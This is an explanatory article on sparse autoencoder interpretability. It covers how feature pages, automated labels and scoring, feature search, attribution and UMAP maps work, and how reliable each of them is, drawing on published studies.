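These tests show what activates the feature, but not what the feature does. For that, the steering control changes the feature's activation while the model runs. In Templeton and colleagues' version, the researchers choose a value $c$, and the software replaces the feature's activation with it at every token. It keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild, so the whole operation comes down to

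$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

In the toy example, $\mathbf{x}$ was (3, 4, 1), and the citation feature had an activation of 0.8 and direction (0, 0, 1). Setting the activation to 5 changes $\mathbf{x}$ to (3, 4, 5.2).

Turning up the code-error feature made Claude produce an error message for code that had no bug. Pushing the feature strongly negative made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have given without its bug. These results show that the feature affects how Claude handles bugs, which shaded examples alone could not show.

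Steering usually takes unnatural settings to get an interesting result, so it shows what a feature can do when forced, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values up to ten times the feature's recorded maximum in either direction. They suspected that they needed such extremes because they were changing one feature alone, when several related ones would normally be active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to repeat a single token forever. Some features also steer the model much better than others, and Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict which ones will.

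### How the choice of text changes the page

The examples, firing rate and histogram all depend on the text that the page's makers ran through the model. Anthropic built its public Claude pages from the Pile and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Neither contains conversations between a person and an assistant like those used in Claude's later training, so a feature that matters mainly in such conversations might look meaningless or dead. Neuronpedia's page for the web-address feature uses chat data instead, so it makes little sense to compare its firing rate with those on Anthropic's pages.

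Neuronpedia ran into a harder version of this problem with an experimental OpenAI model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes it easier to interpret directly. But ordinary Python files contain comments, variable names and quoted text with words that the model never saw in training. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that these words made the top examples uninterpretable. Neuronpedia removed or replaced them, and the examples became easier to understand. The neurons hadn't changed, so a confusing page may just mean that the text was unsuitable.

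The model also needed a different layout because its neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and both can mean something. The SAE features described so far can't go below zero, so a single list of strongest examples is enough for them. Gao and colleagues found a neuron that is positive on a double quotation mark and negative on a single one, which the model uses to close quoted text correctly. An ordinary page would show only the double quotes, so Neuronpedia puts the most positive and most negative examples side by side. For one neuron, the positive examples are the keyword "for" and the negative ones are the function "sorted". Lin and colleagues warn that nobody has fully validated these pages yet.

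The firing rate doesn't help here either, because it counts every nonzero value. Neuronpedia's page for another of the model's neurons lists a rate of 99.867%.

Even a list of examples from both extremes can miss what the values in between mean. Gao and colleagues found a channel, one of the numbers in the residual stream, that tracks how deeply lists are nested in code. The model computes it by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so it is higher inside a nested list than inside a simple one. The average also falls as the text gets longer, and the researchers used this to make the model close long nested lists incorrectly. The strongest examples for this channel would probably be short, deeply nested lists. A reader would need examples from the middle of the range to see that a moderate value could mean either a simple list or a long nested one.

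## Who writes the labels, and how accurate are they?

The label is usually the first thing a visitor reads on a feature's page, and may be the only thing. Language models write most labels. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up 140 features on Neuronpedia and found labels for 113. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, wrote all of them from the features' top-activating examples.

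Nobody can check millions of labels by hand, so language models usually grade them as well.

### Explain, simulate, score

Most later methods build on the one OpenAI used for its 2023 neuron viewer. As Atkinson and Feucht explain in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), it has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation on each token, and writes a short label.
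2. GPT-4 then gets the label and some text without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. OpenAI called this simulation.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two sets of numbers:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(p_t-\bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t-\bar{p})^2}}$$

$a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $p_t$ is the predicted one, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{p}$ are their averages over all tokens in all the texts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated.

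For example, Bills and colleagues came across a neuron that fires at the end of phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose GPT-4 labels it "the word 'stop'". With some made-up activations, the comparison might look like this:

| Text | Real activations | Predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| I / can't / stop | 0, 1, 9 | 0, 0, 10 |
| we / eat / rice | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| buses / stop / here | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0 |

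On the first two texts alone, the score is

$$r = \frac{73.3}{\sqrt{65.3}\times\sqrt{83.3}} \approx 0.99$$

which is almost perfect. Adding the third text brings it down to 0.65, because the label is too broad.

However, the scoring set would probably not include a text like the third one. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that OpenAI's set had only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If one text in 1,000 has an ordinary "stop", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports an actual case in which a label that covered every "stop" got a high score.

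High scores were rare in any case. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 of OpenAI's neurons and found an average score of 0.16. Chen also ignored the labels and predicted 1 for every token in the five top-activating texts and 0 everywhere else, which scored 0.23. GPT-4 had no information about which texts were top-activating, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a label can get much of its score by identifying the right kind of text without identifying the right words.

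OpenAI also used a stricter test, which replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while the model ran and measured how much the model's output changed. This test took too much computation to use widely, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Detection and fuzzing

Even calculating the correlation is expensive, because the scoring model has to predict a number for every token. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline, using an open model from Meta.

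The saving comes from asking the language model simpler questions. One of EleutherAI's features fires on "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", so a reasonable label would be "idioms". In a detection test, the model reads the label and several texts, such as "he was over the moon", and decides which texts activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, each text has some tokens marked, either "over the moon" or some unrelated words, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

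The usual score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of true cases accepted} + \text{share of false cases rejected})$$

If a test has 20 true cases and 5 false ones, a model that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) recommends using both fuzzing and detection because they catch different mistakes. A label such as "the word 'stop'", which identifies the right token but leaves out the context the feature also needs, can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. The researchers also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted texts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. On this evidence,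 fuzzing and detection are about as good as simulation or better, and they are cheaper to run.

However, a rule can score well on Neuronpedia's version of EleutherAI's fuzzing test without using the label. Chen found that the wrongly marked texts had more marks than the correctly marked ones, with averages of 3.6 and 1.9 for features of GPT-2 Small. A rule that only counted the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the labels. The rule had an unfair advantage because Chen gave it the number of marks in the wrong examples. A version without this information still scored higher than the language models on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844.

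The language models may not have been using this shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that counting marks no longer helped, the Llama model that had done some of the original grading scored about the same. Chen also doesn't claim that the scores rank features wrongly. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is much less impressive given that counting marks scores higher.

### An audit of GPT-4's best labels

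Huang and colleagues tested labels with a method that didn't depend on GPT-4's own scores. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label, and the researchers tested whether the neuron fired on them in a sentence. They also collected text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the label.

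The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their labels (precision 0.64), and only half of the text they fired on fitted the label (recall 0.50). The audit treats the label as the prediction, so its precision corresponds to what the previous section called sensitivity, and its recall to specificity. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56.

One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labelled as responding to four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003. The labels still had some value, since labels paired with random neurons had an F1 score of zero. But within this top group, GPT-4's score did not indicate which labels were accurate, as its correlation with the F1 score was −0.1.

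Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons did what their labels suggested. If a neuron carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", then replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They made swaps like this with groups of similarly labeled neurons, in tasks such as comparing numbers, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities.

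In most of the tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons by directly measuring which ones fired on the relevant words worked far better than either, so the layers did contain neurons that mattered, but choosing by label missed them. Part of the problem is using single neurons as the unit of analysis, which better labels wouldn't fix. The researchers never found a task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer.

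Many of the labels were also too vague to test properly. Over 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". "Related food items" could mean Italian food in general, the ingredients of pizza, or both.

### Why a high score can hide a bad label

A label based on the strongest activations tends to describe only those, and a test that uses similar examples won't reveal the problem. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on top examples were more concise and better at ruling out inactive text than labels based on examples from the whole range of activations, but they missed more of the weaker activations. The labels based on the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful. Players of Neuronpedia's old labelling game had noticed that scores could reward the wrong label, and one complained on the site about "GPT's incorrect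 answer, which scores more points".

Some newer projects show the labelling model a wider range of examples. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used examples at several levels of activation, along with inactive ones. It then tested each label by having a model sort new documents by how strongly they activated the feature, which is harder than separating the strongest examples from random text.

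Wider sampling doesn't help when the interesting part of a feature is its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though the texts that activate it have no simple theme. EleutherAI describes a similar case in a smaller model, where the activating tokens were mostly punctuation and words such as prepositions. The labelling model found no pattern until it received the tokens that the feature promotes, which included "her", "she" and "herself".

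Such features can look uninterpretable on the usual tests. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, features with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to explain by their effects. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats a label as a hypothesis and recommends different tests depending on whether the label describes a feature's inputs or its effects. Most feature pages, though, don't show which of the two a label describes.

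### Several labels for one unit

A single phrase is rarely enough to describe a polysemantic neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each unit five labels. PRISM collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations and sorts them into five groups by meaning. A language model then labels each group. If the five labels are very similar, the unit probably has one main meaning.

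To test a label, the researchers had a language model write ten texts that fitted it. They then measured how often these texts activated the unit more strongly than random texts did; chance would give 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single label, but the average over all five was 0.65.

So the individual labels were about as good as OpenAI's, and the gain came from having five of them and counting only the best one. The gain is real if a neuron has several meanings, but someone who sees five labels on a page wouldn't know which one to trust.

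PRISM was less useful for SAE features. On this test, its best labels tied with those from a method that writes one label per feature for GPT-2 Small (0.57 each) and scored slightly lower for Gemma (0.54 to 0.58). PRISM may help less here because SAE features are less mixed than neurons. These results, which come from Kopf and colleagues' own paper, contradict their statement that PRISM's best labels beat the alternatives everywhere. *SAGE* (2025) tackles the same problem as PRISM with an AI agent that tests several candidate labels and revises them.

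### How Neuronpedia's labels compare

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to write labels directly from a feature's direction. The models first learned to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, then wrote several candidate labels for each feature. Another language model wrote texts to fit each candidate. The researchers ran these texts through the model the feature came from and rewarded the labels whose texts activated the feature most strongly.

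They then compared the results with Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, and with labels that stronger models wrote through the same site. The table gives generative accuracy, which measures how often texts written from a label activate the feature:

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer tested | 21% | 40% | 39% | 46% |
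| Gemma 2 9B, second | 28% | 49% | 49% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first | 34% | 56% | 54% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second | 28% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 27B, first | 38% | 44% | 35% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B, second | 16% | 19% | 19% | 27% |

The default labels did badly, and for most of these layers a stronger model wrote much better ones from the same site's data. Most visitors therefore see worse labels than necessary, probably because of cost. *Follow the Features* also mentions cost as a barrier, though only to generating new labels on Neuronpedia.

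SAEExplainer's lead over GPT-5 and Claude is less certain, because its training, unlike theirs, rewarded almost exactly what this test measures. It still led in five of the six layers on two other measures, one of how well a label fits the feature's inputs and one of how well it fits the feature's effects.

Neuronpedia's label for one feature in Gemma 2 9B was much too broad. It described coding syntax and elements of web development, but a text that fitted this label, about a button on a web page, didn't activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's label was about Dart, a programming language, and a text based on it produced an activation of 135.5, compared with the highest Neuronpedia had on record, 80.6.

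The other label was wrong. GPT-5 had described a Llama feature as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. SAEExplainer labelled the feature as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence with three such titles activated it at about four times the recorded maximum. "Hates" is itself a third-person verb ending in "-s", so GPT-5's label may well have fitted every example it saw. He and colleagues chose both cases to show their method at its best, so the table is a better guide to how often labels fail.

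### Are labels good enough for searching?

People often defend labels by saying they only need to help people find features, not describe them exactly. Templeton and colleagues used labels this way. They entered a prompt such as "The Golden Gate Bridge", listed the features most active on the word "Bridge", and skimmed the labels. Besides the feature for the bridge itself, the top five included one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The researchers compared a label to a helpful "variable name", the short name a programmer gives to a piece of data.

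The defence works well for this kind of search. The features' activations decide what goes on the list, so a bad label wastes only a few seconds of the researcher's time reading examples. The defence is much weaker when people search the labels. Someone who searched Neuronpedia's labels for "Dart" would have missed the Dart feature and seen no sign on the screen that they had missed it. Such a search also leaves out every feature without a label, which was 19% of the sample of 140 features mentioned earlier.

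Users sometimes can't check the label they find. For *Follow the Features* (2026), researchers looked up the four features that mattered most in their experiments. Two had a label but no stored activations to check it against, and a third had neither.

Even an accurate label may not single out one feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found only 235 different labels among 722 features that human experts had labelled. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers of two models. The experts' notes show that some of these features fired mainly in algebra, and others in scientific writing or code. On average, someone who knew only a feature's label would have had to choose between about seven features. Detection scores can't reveal this problem, because "plural nouns" may correctly predict when each of the 101 features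 fires.

When several features share a label, a person browsing can open their pages and compare them. The shared label is a bigger problem for a researcher who writes that a model "uses its plural-noun feature", since the reader can't tell which feature that is.

Some researchers already treat published labels with caution. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) writes its own labels from the activating examples and uses Neuronpedia's only as a cross-check. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that brings people back into the labeling process on a larger scale. Three language models label each feature separately, and the tool suggests which features an expert should inspect. The expert decides whether the labels missed something, such as a shared word ending or topic, or whether the feature has no clear pattern. A classifier learns from these decisions and sorts the remaining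 features, which allowed three experts to cover a set of 16,384.

The tool reasonably treats agreement between the three models as a sign that a label is reliable, but Kim and colleagues recognise that the models may share biases. Given a list of film titles containing "Hates", for example, all three could label the feature as being about verbs.

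## How do users find a feature among millions, and what do maps of features show?

Someone who wonders how Gemma represents foxes can search Neuronpedia in two ways. They can compare the word "fox" with the text of every label, or run a sentence about foxes through the model and list the features that respond most strongly. Researchers also rank features by how much they influence a particular output, and the tool SAEfarer ranks them by their connection to a classifier's mistakes. These methods often return different features for the same idea.

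### Searching the labels

A label search has to match words that look different but mean similar things, such as "fox" and "vixen". Neuronpedia uses an embedding model for this, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The site then calculates the cosine similarity between the query's list and each label's list. Feature pages use the same formula to compare directions, but the search compares only text and doesn't use Gemma.

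In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this search to collect features for more than a thousand everyday concepts, keeping labels with a similarity above 0.5. Their search for "fox" returned features about Fox News in multiple layers, so anyone looking for the animal would have to notice the mistake and try another query.

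Large collections also produce a lot of accidental matches. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, counted more than 64 million searchable features for the Gemma 3 models. Suppose one label in 100,000 matches a query by chance, because the label is wrong or the word has a second meaning. (The rate is made up, but the calculation works the same way for any rate.) The expected number of accidental hits is

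$$64{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 640$$

If the collection has ten real features for the concept and the search returns all of them along with 640 false matches, only 10 of the 650 hits are correct, or about 1.5%. If it has none, the search still returns the 640 false matches, so a long list of results is no evidence that the model represents the concept.

Sorting the hits by similarity doesn't fix this, because a wrong label can match the query perfectly. Searching a single dictionary helps more. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, the same rate gives 0.16 accidental hits on average. The visitor can also check whether the hits fire on relevant text. If one accidental hit in 1,000 passes that check by luck, probably none of the 640 will pass.

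### Running text through the model

Users can search for features with their own text instead of by label, though labels still matter when reading the results. By default, Neuronpedia ranks features by their highest activation on any token. If a user selects certain tokens, the site ranks features by the sum of their activations on those tokens. Neuronpedia's guide uses a sentence about the Dickens novel *Great Expectations* as an example. With "Great Expectations" selected, the top result is a feature that fires on the word "Great" and has little to do with the novel.

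The features that fire most strongly on a piece of text often respond to its wording, its punctuation or the start of the text. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes filters that hide the start-of-text token and any feature that fires too often. Given a passage about Magna Carta, the newer search found a feature labelled "historical references" that fired on 14 tokens. The search covers only one dictionary at a time, so users have to guess the right layer first.

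Templeton and colleagues had more success with sets of prompts. They kept only the features active on every prompt about a concept, then removed those also active on unrelated "negative" prompts. Sometimes Claude wrote the prompts, for instance a set about AIs pretending to be good. Negative examples mattered most with images, because some features respond strongly to almost any picture. After the researchers removed features active on a photo of Taylor Swift, the top result for a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge was the bridge feature, followed by two features for San Francisco places and phone numbers.

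With more examples, a researcher can measure how well each feature separates texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. *AxBench* (2025) did this for 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope. The score was AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept activates the feature more than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. Features chosen by their labels scored 0.695 on average. When *AxBench* instead chose the feature that scored best on 144 training examples for each concept, the average on new texts rose to 0.917. The dictionaries usually contained a good feature for the concept, but it often wasn't the one with the matching label.

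*AxBench* is better known for finding that even simple techniques outperform SAEs at steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

### Strong features and influential features

A feature can respond strongly to a text without affecting what the model says next. To find the features that matter for a particular output, Templeton and colleagues used attribution, which estimates how much a feature contributes to the model's preference for one next token over another:

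$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

As before, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction. The new term, $\mathbf{g}$, is the gradient, which lists how the difference between the two tokens' scores would change with a slight increase in each number in the activation.

In the earlier toy example, the dialogue feature had an activation of 4.8 and the citation feature had 0.8. Suppose we ask why the model prefers "2019" to "said" as the next token, and the gradient is (0.1, 0.05, 2). The dialogue feature gets an attribution of 4.8 × 0.1 = 0.48, and the citation feature gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The citation feature therefore has more than three times the influence of the dialogue feature, even though its activation is one-sixth as large.

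Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the prompt *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels* and looked for features that pushed its prediction toward "sad" rather than "happy". The top two by attribution were a feature for needing or wanting to be alone and one for sadness. When they ranked the features by average activation instead, leaving out those that fired on the start of the text, the first feature stayed on top, but the next two responded to the "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". These two describe the prompt accurately but give little insight into how Claude got from John's words to his mood, whereas the sadness feature suggests that Claude had already begun to infer his mood by the middle of the network.

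The difference was larger when the question took several steps. Naming the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball requires identifying his team or city, then California, then Sacramento. The researchers switched off each active feature in turn (ablation) and measured how much this reduced Claude's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five most influential features were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation and the California feature 97th, so someone reading down the usual list of results would probably have stopped long before reaching them.

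Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attributions. Ablation measures a feature's effect more directly, but it requires a separate run of the model for every active feature at every position. Attribution approximates ablation with less compute, and the two had a correlation of 0.8 in these examples.

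As a check, the researchers asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features were still the most influential, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if attribution finds features relevant to the question and not just to the subject. The researchers admit the example was "somewhat cherry-picked". With a different comparison token, the method could return vague features about trivia or geography. On some prompts it found only features for the input's wording or the final answer, perhaps because the steps in between happened in layers that the SAE didn't cover.

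Transluce, a research lab, released Monitor, an interface for this kind of investigation, in October 2024. Monitor works with neurons instead of SAE features. It ranks the neurons active in a conversation and groups those with similar descriptions, so the user can look through a few themes instead of hundreds of neurons. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt says the descriptions come from fairly small open models, with 8 billion parameters, and are at least as good as human-written ones. His team used Monitor to investigate why language models often say 9.8 is smaller than 9.11.

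Grouping neurons makes sense because a single idea is often spread across many of them. But Monitor groups neurons by their descriptions, so a polysemantic neuron may end up under the wrong theme, or under only one of its themes. A group near the top of the list is a plausible cause of the model's mistake, but the user has to switch its neurons off to check.

People who want a feature for steering face a similar choice. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the text that activates the feature matches the tokens the feature promotes. The output score measures how well those tokens match what the model writes when someone turns the feature up. Features with high output scores steered Gemma 2 much better, while those with high input scores had relatively little effect, even when they looked relevant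 to the intended concept.

Some measures of a feature's influence are unreliable. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tested a statistical coefficient that links a feature's activation to the output. For the features it ranked highest, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times larger than the real effect of steering. It also had the wrong sign in 21–50% of cases, depending on the set-up, so a user who trusted it would often have turned a feature up when they should have turned it down. Attribution did predict the effect of steering the same features.

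### How much is missing from the dictionary

None of these searches can find a feature that the SAE never learned. Templeton and colleagues tested how common such gaps are by looking for features for particular people, places and things:

1. They gave Claude a prompt that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token.
2. They took the five strongest features and had Claude write a label for each.
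3. A person judged whether any of the labels singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" didn't count, but "especially Richard Feynman" just about did.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because their search would have missed any borough feature that ranked below the top five or had a vague label.

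Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often the concept appeared in the training text. The researchers checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common elements almost always had a feature, and rare ones didn't. The researchers counted how often each name appeared as a separate word, which overcounts elements like lead, whose names have other meanings.

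For all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A live feature is simply one that isn't dead. This gives rough thresholds for the three dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | about 1.0 million | about once per million tokens |
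| 4M | 35% | about 2.7 million | about once per 2.7 million |
| 34M | 65% | about 12 million | about once per 12 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live features, so comparing their total sizes overstates how many more concepts the largest covers. By the same rule, a dictionary would need roughly a billion live features to cover a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

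Some of the "dead" features may simply be very rare. A feature that fires once per 20 million tokens on average has about a 60% chance of not firing in the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues checked ($e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$). They expect better training to reduce the number of dead features, but rare features will always be hard to distinguish from dead ones without a larger sample.

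### What a failed search means

The London result shows that a model can contain knowledge of something even when nobody can find a feature for it. The knowledge may be spread over several features. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together be enough to identify New York City. A search for "New York City" could miss both, because neither label would contain that phrase.

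The feature might also turn up in another dictionary. Paulo and Belrose advise against treating a dictionary as an exhaustive list, since another training run on the same data gives a different set of features. Rarer features are less likely to reappear. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, stable features, which reappeared in nearly every run, fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable features, which reappeared in almost none. Losing the unstable features may not matter much. The researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features, to make up for the difference in frequency, and the model's predictions still worsened much less.

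A general feature may also exist but not fire on the words the user tried. This is called feature absorption. For example, a feature for words that begin with "z" may not fire on "zebra" because a more specific zebra feature fires instead. Lin looked for the general feature in a Matryoshka SAE, a type designed to reduce this problem by training smaller sets of features nested inside the full dictionary. He entered several z-words and found a promising candidate, but only after relaxing the filter that hides frequent features. The filter removes noise, but also the broad features that some users are looking for. The feature then fired on all 427 z-words he tested from a Scrabble list. That is excellent sensitivity, but the demonstration didn't include words beginning with other letters, so a feature that fired on every English word would also have passed.

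So a single failed search is very weak evidence about the model. The evidence is stronger when the concept is common, because common concepts nearly always had a feature in Templeton and colleagues' tests. It is also stronger when the user has tried several prompts, layers and dictionaries. If all of those searches fail, the SAEs probably have no dedicated feature for the concept. To check whether the model has information about the concept, it is usually quicker to prompt it with a question, as the researchers did with the boroughs.

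### Features that split

A search sometimes returns too many results. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the 4M dictionary had two in its place, and the 34M dictionary had eleven more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Because of it, Claude has no single "San Francisco feature" to look up, and the number of results depends partly on which dictionary the user has opened.

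Bricken and colleagues described the effect in October 2023, using features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, and their 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One of the three responded more strongly to letters and another to digits, but the third followed no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded its examples and found ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for such a feature, so a search by label or prompt would have been unlikely to find it. The researchers found it by starting with a broad feature in the small dictionary and checking which features replaced it in the larger one.

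They suggest that a small dictionary can serve as a summary of a large one. The summary is imperfect, because features can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, and larger dictionaries add subjects that smaller ones lack. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features in the 4M and 34M dictionaries, but no equivalent there in the 1M dictionary.

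### From neighbours to maps

Users can also explore by moving from a feature to its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, since features that have split from one another usually point in similar directions. Around a Claude feature for immunology, Templeton and colleagues found features for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, vaccines and antibodies. They also found immunity in the legal sense, some distance from the rest.

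A list of neighbours shows only one small area, so researchers usually map thousands of features at once with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), a method that reduces long lists of numbers to two coordinates. Coenen and Pearce explain in *Understanding UMAP* that the method first links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, with weaker links to those further away. It then arranges the points on a flat surface so that the links there match the original ones as closely as possible. Users can set how many neighbours each point is linked to and how tightly the points can bunch together.

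A flat map of features unavoidably distorts some of the distances between them. If four unrelated features have directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another, every pair is exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart. On a flat page, at most three points can all be the same distance apart. If we place the four features at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs end up 41% further apart than the pairs along the sides, though nothing in the model corresponds to that difference. A real map has to flatten thousands of features, most of them nearly unrelated.

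UMAP preserves close neighbours best, so a tight cluster of San Francisco features is likely to reflect real similarity between them. Coenen and Pearce warn that the relative sizes of clusters mean nothing and that the distances between them are probably meaningless too. UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists meaningful distances between clusters as one of the method's goals, though the method may not achieve it. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) cites several studies that advise against interpreting these distances on UMAP maps, and found that scientists commonly do it anyway. If a map places the earthquake cluster next to San Francisco and the cooking cluster on the far side, that isn't good evidence that Claude represents earthquakes as more closely related to the city. Comparing the features' cosine similarities would show whether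 it does.

UMAP can also show clusters where the data have none, especially when it considers only a few neighbours. The best proofs concern t-SNE, an older method that works in a similar way. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that data with strong clusters and data with arbitrarily weak ones can produce the same clustered picture. It gives an example in which t-SNE draws two distinct clusters from points that were almost all equally far apart.

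Both methods involve some randomness, so it helps to draw the map several times. A pattern that disappears on the second run is weak evidence of real structure. However, *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that some maps are extremely stable even though they show only noise, so a pattern that appears in every run isn't necessarily real either. The paper mentions a project to sequence a million Americans' genomes, which drew criticism for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The groups looked well separated, but this was an artefact of the method.

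### Two maps of Gemma

In October 2025, Hussein and colleagues at Google published a conventional UMAP map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features as part of their introduction to SAEs. Each feature is a dot, coloured by group. An algorithm groups similar features, and a language model names each group. Visitors can hover over a dot to read its label. The map is easy to use and gives a quick impression of what the dictionary covers. Many of the features concern programming, which probably reflects Gemma's training data.

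Hussein and colleagues invite visitors to search the map "to see if a given feature is present in Gemma Scope". The map can't answer that question, because it shows only about one in 1,800 of the collection's more than 30 million features. The amount of code on the map is also hard to interpret. Counting dots is safer than comparing areas, but if code features split more than others as dictionaries grow, code will fill more of the map without any change in the model.

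Yan and colleagues built SAE Semantic Explorer partly because they thought maps like this were misleading. Users load a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and the tool retrieves only the matching features from each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. It shows these features on a UMAP map and in a ball mapper graph.

The software builds the graph from distances in the original space. It draws balls of the same radius around enough features that every feature falls inside at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and a line connects two nodes if their balls share a feature. By default, the software shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features.

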